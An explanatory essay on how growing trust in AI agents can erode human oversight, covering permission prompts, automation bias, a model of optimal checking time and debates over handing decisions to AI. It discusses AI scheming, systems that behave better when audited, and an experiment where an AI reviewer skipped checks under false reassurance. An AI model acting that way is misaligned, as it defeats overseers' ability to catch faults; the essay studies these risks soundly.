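# Deference to trusted AI and the erosion of human oversight

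## Trust, deference and the job of the human overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and have the ability and authority to correct or reject its work or to stop it. Lawmakers treat oversight as a safeguard against the faults of AI systems, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The overseer often also works with the system every day and may come to trust it. Researchers in psychology, computer science and philosophy disagree about whether that trust weakens oversight and, if so, how much that matters.

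Coding agents offer a simple case. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and acts through tools, such as the command line, where programmers type instructions to a computer. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts with permission only to read, according to the company's documentation. Before it edits a file, runs a test or executes most commands, it shows a permission prompt, a request for the user's approval. The user can refuse, approve the action once, or allow it from then on.

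Suppose a developer starts to work this way. On the first day she reads every command, looks up the options she does not know, and rejects one command because it would delete a folder she still needs. Six months later, nothing has gone wrong and the prompts look the same, but she approves most of them within a second. An approved command can still write anywhere her user account can, including outside the project's folder. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announces ways to reduce the number of prompts, warns of "approval fatigue", in which users might stop paying close attention to what they approve.

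According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, terminal sessions now normally start in auto mode instead of Manual mode, and a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The company adds that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. A developer who checks actions herself in Manual mode today therefore does so because she or her employer chose it. An earlier version of Anthropic's security page stated that users were responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them.

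### What an overseer must be able to do

Answering a prompt is not enough to count as oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk. They ask what a person needs in order to do that, and conclude that she oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets all of four conditions.

The developer needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide. She must understand roughly what a command will do, what could go wrong and what she could do about it, but she doesn't need perfect knowledge. She also needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which she has if she can refuse a command. Sterz and colleagues rule out what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or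 a workplace that disregards the reviewer's actions by default.

Self-control, in their sense, is the overseer's ability to choose any course of action open to her and follow through. Their example of its loss is a person who monitors a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means she must want to reduce the risks while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. Lazy and malicious reviewers both fail this condition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, acknowledges that designers may not be able to prevent bad intentions but suggests that satisfying work makes good ones more likely.

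These conditions can be met to different degrees, and the degree needed depends on the setting. A person who screens university applications may only need to be able to disregard the system's recommendation and report the problem, whereas someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility. It follows that an organisation cannot make someone responsible for catching faults just by giving her a button. If she has no means of understanding what she approves, the responsibility must lie elsewhere.

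After six months of smooth running, the developer can still refuse a command as easily as on the first day, so her causal power is unchanged. If trust does damage, it does so through the other three conditions: she stops looking closely enough to know what a command does, her attention drifts, or she no longer sees careful reading as part of her job. Sterz and colleagues list automation bias, the habit of giving automated advice more weight than the other evidence supports, as a threat to only these three. An employer who inspects the software can confirm that the refuse option works, but not that the other conditions are met.

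A developer who oversees a coding agent also wants the code finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents blur the line between user and overseer by design, because the agents ask their users for approval as they work. The user has to judge whether each step is accurate, safe and free of unwelcome consequences while pursuing her own goal. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar conflict in hiring. A manager who must invite the best candidates may also have to guard against unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. These duties conflict when the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper.

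The double role has advantages. The developer knows what she asked for, which a reviewer from another department would have to reconstruct, and her expertise may let her spot an error that a stranger would miss. But she also has a stake in the decision, because every refusal delays her own work.

### Trust, reliance, deference and compliance

Everyday speech uses "trust" for both an attitude and the behaviour of relying on something, as when we say the developer "trusts" the agent because she approves its commands without reading them. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. The agent can be a person or a machine. More simply, trust is the expectation that a system will do its task well. A person relies on a system when she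 acts on its output, whatever she thinks of it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, makes the same distinction and notes that an observer can record reliance directly, while measuring trust, a psychological state, calls for something like a questionnaire.

In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

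Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and overtrust when it exceeds that. Lee and See add that trust can be specific to a function or cover a system as a whole. For the developer, six months of harmless file edits are good evidence about file edits but much weaker evidence about a command that changes a live database. If her trust has spread from file edits to such commands, it exceeds what her experience supports, even though she remembers that experience accurately.

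Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two ways of treating the output of a system that is better placed than its user to know the answer. The output can replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim, or she can weigh it together with those reasons, as Lange prefers. Lange calls both deference. For oversight, the word is most useful in the narrower sense of letting the system's judgement replace one's own, because a reviewer who does this has nothing left to compare the output with.

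Compliance is doing what someone or something asks, because of the request. It need not involve any change of mind.

The four usually occur together, but not always. Suppose a program keeps crashing, and a coding agent attributes the crashes to an outdated library and proposes an upgrade. Four members of the team respond.

- Ruth expects the agent to be right, because it has been right about such things before. Company rules bar AI-written changes to this program, so she leaves the proposal aside and investigates the crash herself. She trusts the agent and does nothing with its output.
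- Omar thinks the diagnosis is probably wrong. Customers are locked out, however, and he has no better idea, so he installs the upgrade on his own initiative. He relies on the agent without trusting it or giving up his own opinion.
- Jan is new to this kind of software and has no settled view of how good the agent is. He had a theory of his own about the crash, drops it on reading the agent's, and from then on takes the library to be the cause. The repair is not his job and he takes no action. He has deferred.
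- Lucy considers the diagnosis poor. The agent asks her to confirm that she has read it; she clicks to confirm because it asks, and then writes her own repair from scratch. She complies, and nothing from the diagnosis enters her work.

Jan's case is contrived, since people who give up their own view mostly do so because they expect the other party to be right. Omar's case is quite ordinary. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, calls it "reliance without trust", and because it occurs, nobody can infer a person's trust from her conduct.

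Research on alarms gives "compliance" and "reliance" narrower meanings. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that an operator complies when she acts on an alert and relies when she refrains from acting because no alert has sounded. Reliance in this sense matters for AI agents that interrupt the user only when something looks dangerous, because the user takes the absence of an interruption as a reason not to act.

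### The verdict and the scrutiny behind it

Each time the developer answers a prompt, she approves or rejects a command. Logs normally record only this verdict, and not her scrutiny, which is the effort she put into examining the command beforehand. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person who understands nothing about an agent's output can satisfy a procedure that asks only for approval or rejection. He calls such a procedure "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement". He also says that approval is not itself a fault, because a one-word answer can follow real deliberation when the agent's reasons are on record and the approver has read them. A short answer therefore doesn't establish rubber-stamping, which is approval without enough examination to find a fault.

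A high approval rate does not establish whether a reviewer is checking the commands. If one command in a hundred is faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of commands and a reviewer who never looks approves 100 per cent.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Let *q* be the share of commands that are faulty and *d* the share of faulty commands that the reviewer catches, and assume for simplicity that she never rejects a good one. Her rejection rate is then *q* × *d*, and the share of all commands that are faulty and slip past her is *q* × (1 − *d*). Say that 4 per cent of commands are faulty at first and she catches half of them. She rejects 2 per cent and misses 2 per cent. Some months later she rejects only 1 per cent. Two histories fit that number:

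| | Faulty commands (*q*) | Share caught (*d*) | Rejected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Later, if the agent has improved | 2% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Later, if she examines less | 4% | 25% | 1% | 3% |

In the first history, oversight is as good as it was and fewer faults get through. In the second, the reviewer catches half as large a share of the faults as before. The log of verdicts is the same in both. Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations track how often reviewers disagree with an agent, and they read a decline as a possible sign of growing acquiescence. A decline is a reason to look further, but these figures can't show which history occurred. To find out, someone has to know independently which commands were faulty, for example by planting known faults, called seeded errors, to test whether the reviewer finds them.

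Even when an AI's output is correct, people may accept it for different reasons. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a record of acceptance does not show whether the person followed the AI or had reached the same answer independently. A developer who approves a harmless command may have read it, or may have approved it unread and been lucky that it was harmless.

### The erosion argument

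With these distinctions in hand, the worry about trusted AI can take the form of an argument with four premises.

1. Trust in an AI system grows as people use it and see few failures.
2. As their trust grows, they examine its work less.
3. Because they examine it less, they miss faults that they would have caught before.
4. Those faults cost more than the saved attention is worth.

If all four hold, growing trust makes oversight worse on balance. This erosion argument does not require the system to deteriorate or its users to be foolish.

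The first premise concerns the failures that people *see*, which gives the argument much of its force. A developer who reads less of an agent's work notices fewer of its faults. If some of the faults she misses do no immediate harm, the agent will seem more reliable than it is, and her inattention will increase her trust in it. The loop breaks when a missed fault causes visible trouble. How soon that happens depends on the work. A broken test shows up within minutes, while a security hole may stay hidden for years.

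The second premise links an attitude to an activity, and Lee and See's account gives reason to expect only a tendency there. The third is easy to overstate, because reading less misses only the faults that reading would have found. If the developer could not have recognised a dangerous command on her first and most careful day, her later haste made no difference to whether she caught it, because she lacked epistemic access from the start. The fourth premise compares the time careful reading takes with the harm it would prevent. At 200 prompts a day and half a minute each, careful reading takes an hour and forty minutes. Whether that is too much depends on how many faults it would catch and how bad they would be, which is different for a hobby project and a hospital's records.

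Mitchell and colleagues make the closest published argument to this one. They argue that extended use of AI systems erodes the capacities that oversight requires, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument is broader than the four premises because it includes fatigue and loss of skill, either of which could impair a reviewer who does not trust the system at all. They also consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. Their main reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during a plan with many steps. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder than evaluating search results, but not that people will fail to learn how to do it.

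Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more reserved in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts. They report the concern that weaker decision-making skills could impair human oversight of AI in critical sectors, but describe such wider effects as "highly speculative" for now. Their caution applies to the society-wide consequences of lost skill, whereas the four premises are about individual reviewers and are easier to test.

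Two rival views accept much of what the erosion argument describes. The first holds that reduced checking is reasonable. Attention is limited, so a person with good evidence that a system seldom errs does well to spend it elsewhere. Sterz and colleagues allow that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably, though they warn that the overseer will know less about the situation. A defender of this view can accept the first three premises and deny the fourth. She will ask whether the developer's trust is calibrated, and if it is, she will see quick approvals as a sensible division of labour.

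The other view is that reviews fail because of workload and incentives, not trust. A reviewer who has a few seconds for each case will miss faults however sceptical she is. Sterz and colleagues mention that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let its output stand when they cannot easily justify the override. If this view is right, the second premise is wrong about the cause. Scrutiny may well fall over the months, but it falls because the prompts multiply while the deadlines stay the same.

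The developer's case could support either view, or both, and what would help her depends on the cause. If she trusts the agent too much, a reminder of its past errors should make her read more carefully. If she already knows about those errors but has 200 prompts to clear before lunch, the reminder will change nothing, and she needs fewer prompts or more time.

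## When deferring to an AI and checking it less is reasonable

An editor who has worked with the same translator for ten years no longer compares every sentence with the original, and few would call that negligent. A developer who reads fewer of a coding agent's commands after six good months may likewise have learned that the agent is reliable. Calibrated trust rules out trusting too little as well as too much, so she would be wrong to keep treating a reliable agent as she did on the first day. Checking less is reasonable as long as she has evidence that the agent is reliable on the kind of work she has stopped reading.

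### What a client may do and an overseer may not

The preemption view is the fullest philosophical defence of deference. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, developed it for authority over action, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Lange restates it for AI as the view that the output of a recognised authority should replace the user's own reasons. The main argument for it is based on track record. If the authority is reliably right more often than you are, your best policy is to adopt its answer every time, and mixing in your own opinion risks making the result worse.

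Suppose an AI tax adviser answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Its client would get 80 right on her own, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 23 questions, of which the adviser is right on 19 and the client on 4. If she always adopts the adviser's answer, she gets 95 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she averages 87.5, and if she always follows her own opinion, she gets 80.

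The client wants right answers, so preemption is good advice for her. But suppose a firm gives her the adviser's 100 answers, five of which are wrong, and asks her to catch the mistakes. If she lets the adviser's answers replace her reasons, she approves all 100 and catches none. If she works out each answer herself, she disagrees with the adviser on 23, including four of the five mistakes. The firm can then look up the law on those 23 questions. If that settles them correctly, it ends up with 99 right answers and one mistake, which she and the adviser both made.

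A defender of preemption can reply that the view is about belief, so the overseer may believe the adviser's answer and still report that she reached a different one herself. This is fair, but she has to work out her own answer to report it, so deferring no longer saves her the effort that made it attractive.

Lange rejects preemption for AI. Users who know a system's record may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account when it has not. They also get fewer warnings than they would from a human expert, who may hesitate or contradict himself. (This objection applies less to language models, whose output does include hedges and explanations, than to image classifiers.) And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis loses her reasons without getting new ones.

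Lange's preferred alternative, weighing the output together with one's own reasons, is the total-evidence view. His rule is to defer by default, and to withhold or revisit deference in four situations, each of which the developer could meet:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself. The agent has a good record on file edits, and it now proposes to change a live database.
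- There are signs of bias or recurring error, such as the same wrong setting in three commands.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. She may know that a folder holds a customer's only copy of some records.

Lange sees this as an argument for human control that does not depend on moral or political values, since someone has to be able to notice these situations. He expects few current AI systems to meet the conditions for justified deference easily, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

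The rule is sensible for a client, but it does not specify how hard an overseer must look for reasons the system missed. Lange wants users to stay attuned to a system's weaknesses, but a reviewer who never opens the file will never come across such a reason, and the rule as written allows her to go on deferring.

Weighing all the evidence also doesn't settle what she should do when she finds a disagreement. In the tax example, the adviser is right in 19 of 23 disputes, so without special information she should believe in each dispute that its answer is probably correct. But there is more than a one-in-six chance that it is wrong, and if a wrong answer means a large fine, the dispute deserves another hour of work. How long she should keep checking depends on the effort involved and the harm a mistake would do, as well as on the evidence.

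### How long to check

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out that second question with mathematics from search theory, which US Navy analysts set out in the 1940s. An AI system produces a draft and a reviewer decides in advance how many minutes to spend checking it. Her choice depends on four quantities:

- *q*, the error rate, is the probability that a draft contains a fault.
- *κ* (the Greek letter kappa) is the mean number of minutes it takes to find a fault that is there.
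- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair a fault she has found.
- *c* is the cost, also in minutes, of a fault she misses, whoever pays it.

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one fault that matters and that the reviewer searches steadily without getting a better idea of where it might be. If there is a fault, the chance that she has not found it after *V* minutes is *e*^(−*V*/*κ*). If *κ* is five minutes, she would miss 37 per cent of faults after five minutes and 14 per cent after ten.

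The best checking time follows from asking what one more minute is worth. After *V* minutes, the probability that the draft contains a fault she hasn't found is *q* × *e*^(−*V*/*κ*). In the next minute she has a chance of roughly 1/*κ* of finding it if it is there. Finding it saves *c* − *R*, because she pays for a repair instead of the damage. The expected saving from that minute is therefore

*q* × *e*^(−*V*/*κ*) × (*c* − *R*) / *κ*.

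She should go on checking while this is more than one minute. At the start *V* is zero, and the first minute pays for itself only if *q* is greater than

threshold = *κ* / (*c* − *R*).

Below that error rate she should not check at all. Above it, she should stop when the next minute is worth exactly one minute, which happens at

best checking time = *κ* × ln(*q* / threshold),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

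Suppose a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to undo if the reviewer misses it. In minutes, *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85 per cent. Suppose also that one draft in ten is faulty. The table compares reviewers who differ only in their beliefs about the error rate. The last column adds up checking, repairs and the expected damage from missed faults.

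| What the reviewer believes | Minutes of checking | Share of drafts that go out faulty | Expected total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of drafts are faulty (correct) | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| 1% are faulty | 0.8 | 8.5% | 51.8 min |
| All are faulty | 23.9 | 0.08% | 25.4 min |

The reviewer who believes the error rate is 1 per cent looks the most productive because she finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner than the calibrated reviewer. But the additional faults she misses add about 46 minutes per draft, so she loses 33.5 minutes. The reviewer who expects a fault in every draft is also wrong by a factor of ten but loses only about 7 minutes. If a reviewer cannot tell how good a system is, she therefore loses less time by being too suspicious than by being too trusting.

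The most important result for the erosion argument is that a better system can save the reviewer time without improving the quality of the drafts that go out. Suppose the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent and the reviewer notices. Her best checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 4.3, but the share of drafts that go out faulty stays at 0.85 per cent. Lijo's formulas give the same share for any error rate above the threshold, because the reviewer always stops checking when the remaining risk has fallen to the same level. Below the threshold she doesn't check at all, so further improvements in the system do improve quality.

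This complicates the use of seeded errors to test a reviewer. The calibrated reviewer finds 92 per cent of faults when she checks for 12.3 minutes and 58 per cent when she checks for 4.3 minutes. A tester would see her catch rate fall by more than a third, although she has done nothing wrong and no more of the system's own faults get past her than before. To tell whether she has become careless, the tester would also need to know how often the system errs, not counting the seeded errors.

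The argument for checking less is therefore sound under stated conditions. If the error rate is below the threshold, the fourth premise of the erosion argument fails, because the harm from missed faults is smaller than the value of the attention needed to catch them. But the error rate is hard to know. If it were exactly at the threshold of 0.85 per cent, a run of 100 drafts would still contain no faults about 43 per cent of the time, so 100 clean drafts are weak evidence that the rate is below the threshold. Lijo asks for enough clean drafts that such luck would occur at most 5 per cent of the time, which in this example means 352.

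Someone must also have examined all 352 cases properly. Six months without a noticed problem do not count if the developer approved the commands without reading them. She needs a record of careful checking before she can justify her decision to stop checking carefully, and that record applies only to the kind of task she checked.

### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model in an experiment that used AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs that each contained nine figures from three companies' quarterly accounts. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the accounts one line at a time. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile whenever the stated error rate was above 4.5 per cent.

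When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always looked up all nine lines or none. It looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews at a 2 per cent error rate, and checked every line in all reviews at 10 per cent and above. Lijo then used 40 drafts, of which 30 per cent were faulty. The reviewer missed no errors when it was given the true rate. When it was told the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of damage per draft.

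False reassurance made the reviewer check less but did not impair its judgement of what it did check. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. An added instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3 per cent figure unverified and then checked nothing. The result is weak evidence about people, because it comes from one model with the costs written into its prompt, whereas people get tired and are not given explicit costs.

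Lijo re-examines an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged it correctly but checked little because they saw little at stake in an experiment. Lijo concludes that the published data cannot separate the two explanations. Records of how experienced users treat AI agents are ambiguous in the same way, since they could reflect either too much trust or well-calibrated trust.

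### Where the calculation breaks down

The model includes the full loss from a missed fault, whoever bears it, but a real reviewer may not. Suppose she bears a tenth of it, 60 minutes instead of 600. Her threshold for checking rises to 5/50, or 10 per cent, so with one draft in ten faulty she has no reason to check. The expected loss to everyone combined is then 60 minutes per draft, whereas a proper check would reduce it to 18.3. Oversight fails here even though her trust is perfectly calibrated, which favours the rival view that reviews fail because of incentives. Such cases are common, since a security hole in a program mostly harms its customers, and if a company trains its next model on her approvals, that model's users may be harmed too.

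The audit rule is impractical for rare faults that take very long to fix. If a missed fault takes 1,000 hours to fix, the threshold falls to about 0.008 per cent and the reviewer needs some 36,000 clean audits before she can stop. At 40 a day, that is more than three years of work, and the system will almost certainly have changed by then. People also tend to overlook targets that seldom appear, though Lijo says his experiment does not address this effect. If it occurs here, *κ* rises as the system improves, and the reviewer is slowest at finding the faults that matter most.

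The audit rule also assumes that faults are independent. In the experiment, the AI that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, but these came from only 20 sets of company filings, and Lijo calls it generous to count them as 140 separate audits. A coding agent that misunderstands one library may repeat the mistake in every program that uses it, and a thousand clean audits of other programs would not reveal the problem. An update can also change the error rate overnight, and a reviewer who has stopped checking would not notice. Reviewers therefore have reason to keep checking a few drafts even below the threshold, since a check can reveal a change in the error rate as well as catch a fault. The model omits this benefit because it takes the reviewer's belief about the error rate as given.

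If faults are concealed so well that finding one takes an hour on average instead of five minutes, *κ* is 60 and the threshold rises to just over 10 per cent. The best checking time is then zero even when one draft in ten is faulty. This is correct for a reviewer who can only search the draft, as her time would be better spent elsewhere. But the drafts are as dangerous as before, so her employer should not take her low checking time as a sign of safety. He should look for a better way of checking or stop using the system for this work. The problem is worse if an AI system can tell when someone is auditing it and behaves better then, because the audits would underestimate its usual error rate.

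### Handing over on purpose

Some AI safety researchers think people will eventually have to rely on AI for work they cannot check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the extreme case, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage other large risks and make the strategic decisions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects that refusing to defer will become harder to sustain as systems improve and competitors use them. Its conditions for doing so safely are demanding:

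- The systems must not be scheming, which means secretly working against the people who rely on them.
- They must do good work in good faith even on messy, open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check well.
- They need what the organisation calls wisdom, including sound judgement in fields where feedback is poor or absent.
- They must remain corrigible, meaning open to correction by a particular group of people or an institution that people run.
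- They should be only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are harder to align and to control.

Redwood Research mostly assumes that scheming and systems that behave differently when tested have been dealt with separately, though it acknowledges that scheming accounts for a large part of the difficulty. It says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that buying more time would be far better, but it considers such deference probably the best option if no time is left. Short of full deference, people could hand over some tasks and keep control of others. Even under full deference, Redwood Research wants people to keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

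Forecasters who write about such transfers distinguish trust handoffs from decision handoffs. In a trust handoff, an AI system could seriously harm its users, and they depend on it not to. In a decision handoff, the system makes the decisions, either openly or because the person who formally decides accepts whatever it recommends. The developer who could not spot a vulnerability if her agent planted one has made a small trust handoff, even if she chooses every feature of the program herself. If she also accepts the agent's design choices after a two-second glance, she has handed off decisions.

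Trusting an AI to be honest and obedient requires different evidence from trusting it to make decisions alone. A board can be sure that a chief executive will never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still not want her to set the organisation's course, because her priorities differ from its own. An AI system might likewise be honest and obedient but a poor choice to decide things alone. Critics object that nobody can say when a handoff of trust has taken place. For example, shareholders spend little time overseeing a company whose staff could ruin it by acting together, yet few people would say the shareholders have handed over trust. The objection is weaker for handoffs of decisions, since a company can find out how often its managers depart from an AI's recommendation and whether they examined it first.

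Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should hand over most high-stakes decisions to AI. The pseudonymous blogger wrote it as a guest essay for the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. The blogger argues that AI systems could become more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change. This handover would have six conditions. The systems must show strong evidence of alignment, an aptitude for moral philosophy, a willingness to revise their values, stable preferences and far greater intelligence than ours. They must also first prove themselves on low-stakes decisions, after which people must spend a period making important decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

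That last condition depends on how people behave during the trial period. If officials form their own view before they consult the system, their disagreements with it will show where it goes wrong, as in the tax example. If they approve its advice unread, even years without apparent problems will add no evidence that it is reliable. Bentham's Bulldog also compares handoff to representative democracy, in which citizens already leave most decisions to others. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because voters can remove a government at the next election, and AI systems would end up making nearly every important decision in the future the essay favours.

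In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly over this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both publicly supported keeping people in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, but Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society, which he opposes, and AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer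 drug.

Mills reports that supporters of handing over decisions use the example of driverless cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. The track-record argument works well for cars because anyone can count crashes and compare the rates. Nobody has a comparable count for decisions about economic policy or the design of the next AI system, where the right answer may stay in dispute for years. Amodei's distinction avoids part of this problem. But a government that delegates one task after another, including reviewing the results, could end up with officials who sign what AI systems have decided, even though nobody proposed that AI should govern.

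Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Five days later Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know handing control to AI is unpopular but have no better plan. He writes that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

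Both sides were arguing about whether to hand over power deliberately. A month earlier, Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, had described a different route. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that many in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of companies and governing bodies, because they think this is inevitable rather than good. Ball rejects this view and notes that people have kept their jobs and influence better than its adherents would have predicted. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who told her that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other option.

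Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry that people will drift into handing control to AI by arguing that even a gradual handover needs some distinct decisions, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system. That may be true of formal powers, but a person who answers permission prompts or signs off on work as a manager can stop examining what they approve without any change in the law or their job description.

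After 352 careful audits of file edits find no faults, the developer's employer could deliberately decide to let the agent edit files in the project folder without asking. A person would still review database commands. The company would name someone to examine a sample of edits every month, and it would require approval again if the sample turned up a serious fault or the agent's maker released a new version. Suppose another company keeps every approval prompt, but its developers stop reading them. Unexamined edits reach the project folder in both companies, but in the second nobody has estimated the error rate, database commands also go through unread, and the managers still believe that a person is checking.

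## Automation complacency and automation bias

Decades before coding agents existed, psychologists began to study people who stop checking a machine. Many early experiments used flight simulators, because pilots have to fly the aircraft while monitoring the computers that help them. This work produced the concepts of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants, and automation bias, which means giving automated advice too much weight. Sterz and colleagues list automation bias as a threat to oversight.

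Automation complacency is a failure to monitor a system closely enough, while automation bias is a mistake in weighing evidence. Suppose a coding agent reports that a program has passed all its tests. A developer who accepts the report without opening the test log is complacent if the agent's record doesn't justify skipping that check. Her colleague opens the log and sees that a test has failed, but wrongly decides that the log must be out of date because the agent is usually right. He shows automation bias because he checked the agent's work properly but misjudged the evidence.

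Experimenters usually count errors, and they sort them by what the system did. A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem that the system did not flag, and a commission error when she follows advice that is wrong. Either error can come from not looking or from misjudging what one sees:

| | The reviewer did not look at the other evidence | The reviewer looked but gave it too little weight |
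|---|---|---|
| Omission error: the agent's report leaves out a failed test | She never opens the log | She sees the failure and assumes the agent would have mentioned it if it mattered |
| Commission error: the agent proposes to delete a folder that is still in use | She approves without opening the folder | She finds recent files in it and approves anyway |

To distinguish automation complacency from automation bias, an experimenter has to record what people looked at as well as what they decided. Both definitions assume there is a right amount of checking or a right weight to give advice. Lijo calculates that a reviewer can sensibly check nothing if faults are rare enough and do little enough harm, so a missed fault does not by itself prove complacency.

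### Why steady reliability makes people look away

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they describe as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

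The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed constant, either low or high, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than the others.

A plausible explanation lies in how people divide their attention among three tasks. Someone who neglects the tracking task soon sees the result, but nothing alerts her to a malfunction that she and the routine both miss. While the routine's reliability is constant, each ten minutes resembles the last, and nothing prompts her to check the gauges more often. When its reliability alternates, a bad stretch every 20 minutes gives her a new reason to check them.

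A good coding agent resembles the constant condition. It makes few mistakes, spread over months of similar work, and the developer who reviews its commands also has other tasks.

The experiment gives good support to the third premise of the erosion argument, that people who examine less miss faults they would otherwise have caught. Participants missed failures when they had other work, but detected them very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant.

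Support for the second premise, that growing trust reduces scrutiny, is mixed. Detection was worse when the machine's behaviour was steady, as the premise predicts, but only when other tasks competed for attention, as the workload view predicts. In one of the constant conditions, reliability stayed low. People can get used to a mediocre machine without thinking highly of it, so steadiness may reduce monitoring through habit as well as through trust.

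### Missed events and wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both kinds of error in their 1999 study *Does automation bias decision-making?* According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect.

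Volunteers who had only the flight instruments monitored better than those who also had an automated aid. People with the aid missed events when it did not prompt them. They also followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and the other indicators, even though those indicators were always correct and in plain view.

The commission errors are hard to defend as reasonable deference. The tax adviser's client had good reason to side with the adviser, but in the simulator the instruments were always right and the aid was only usually right, so a participant who compared them should have sided with the instruments every time. Some participants may never have compared them, and their errors would count as failures to look, in the left-hand column of the table.

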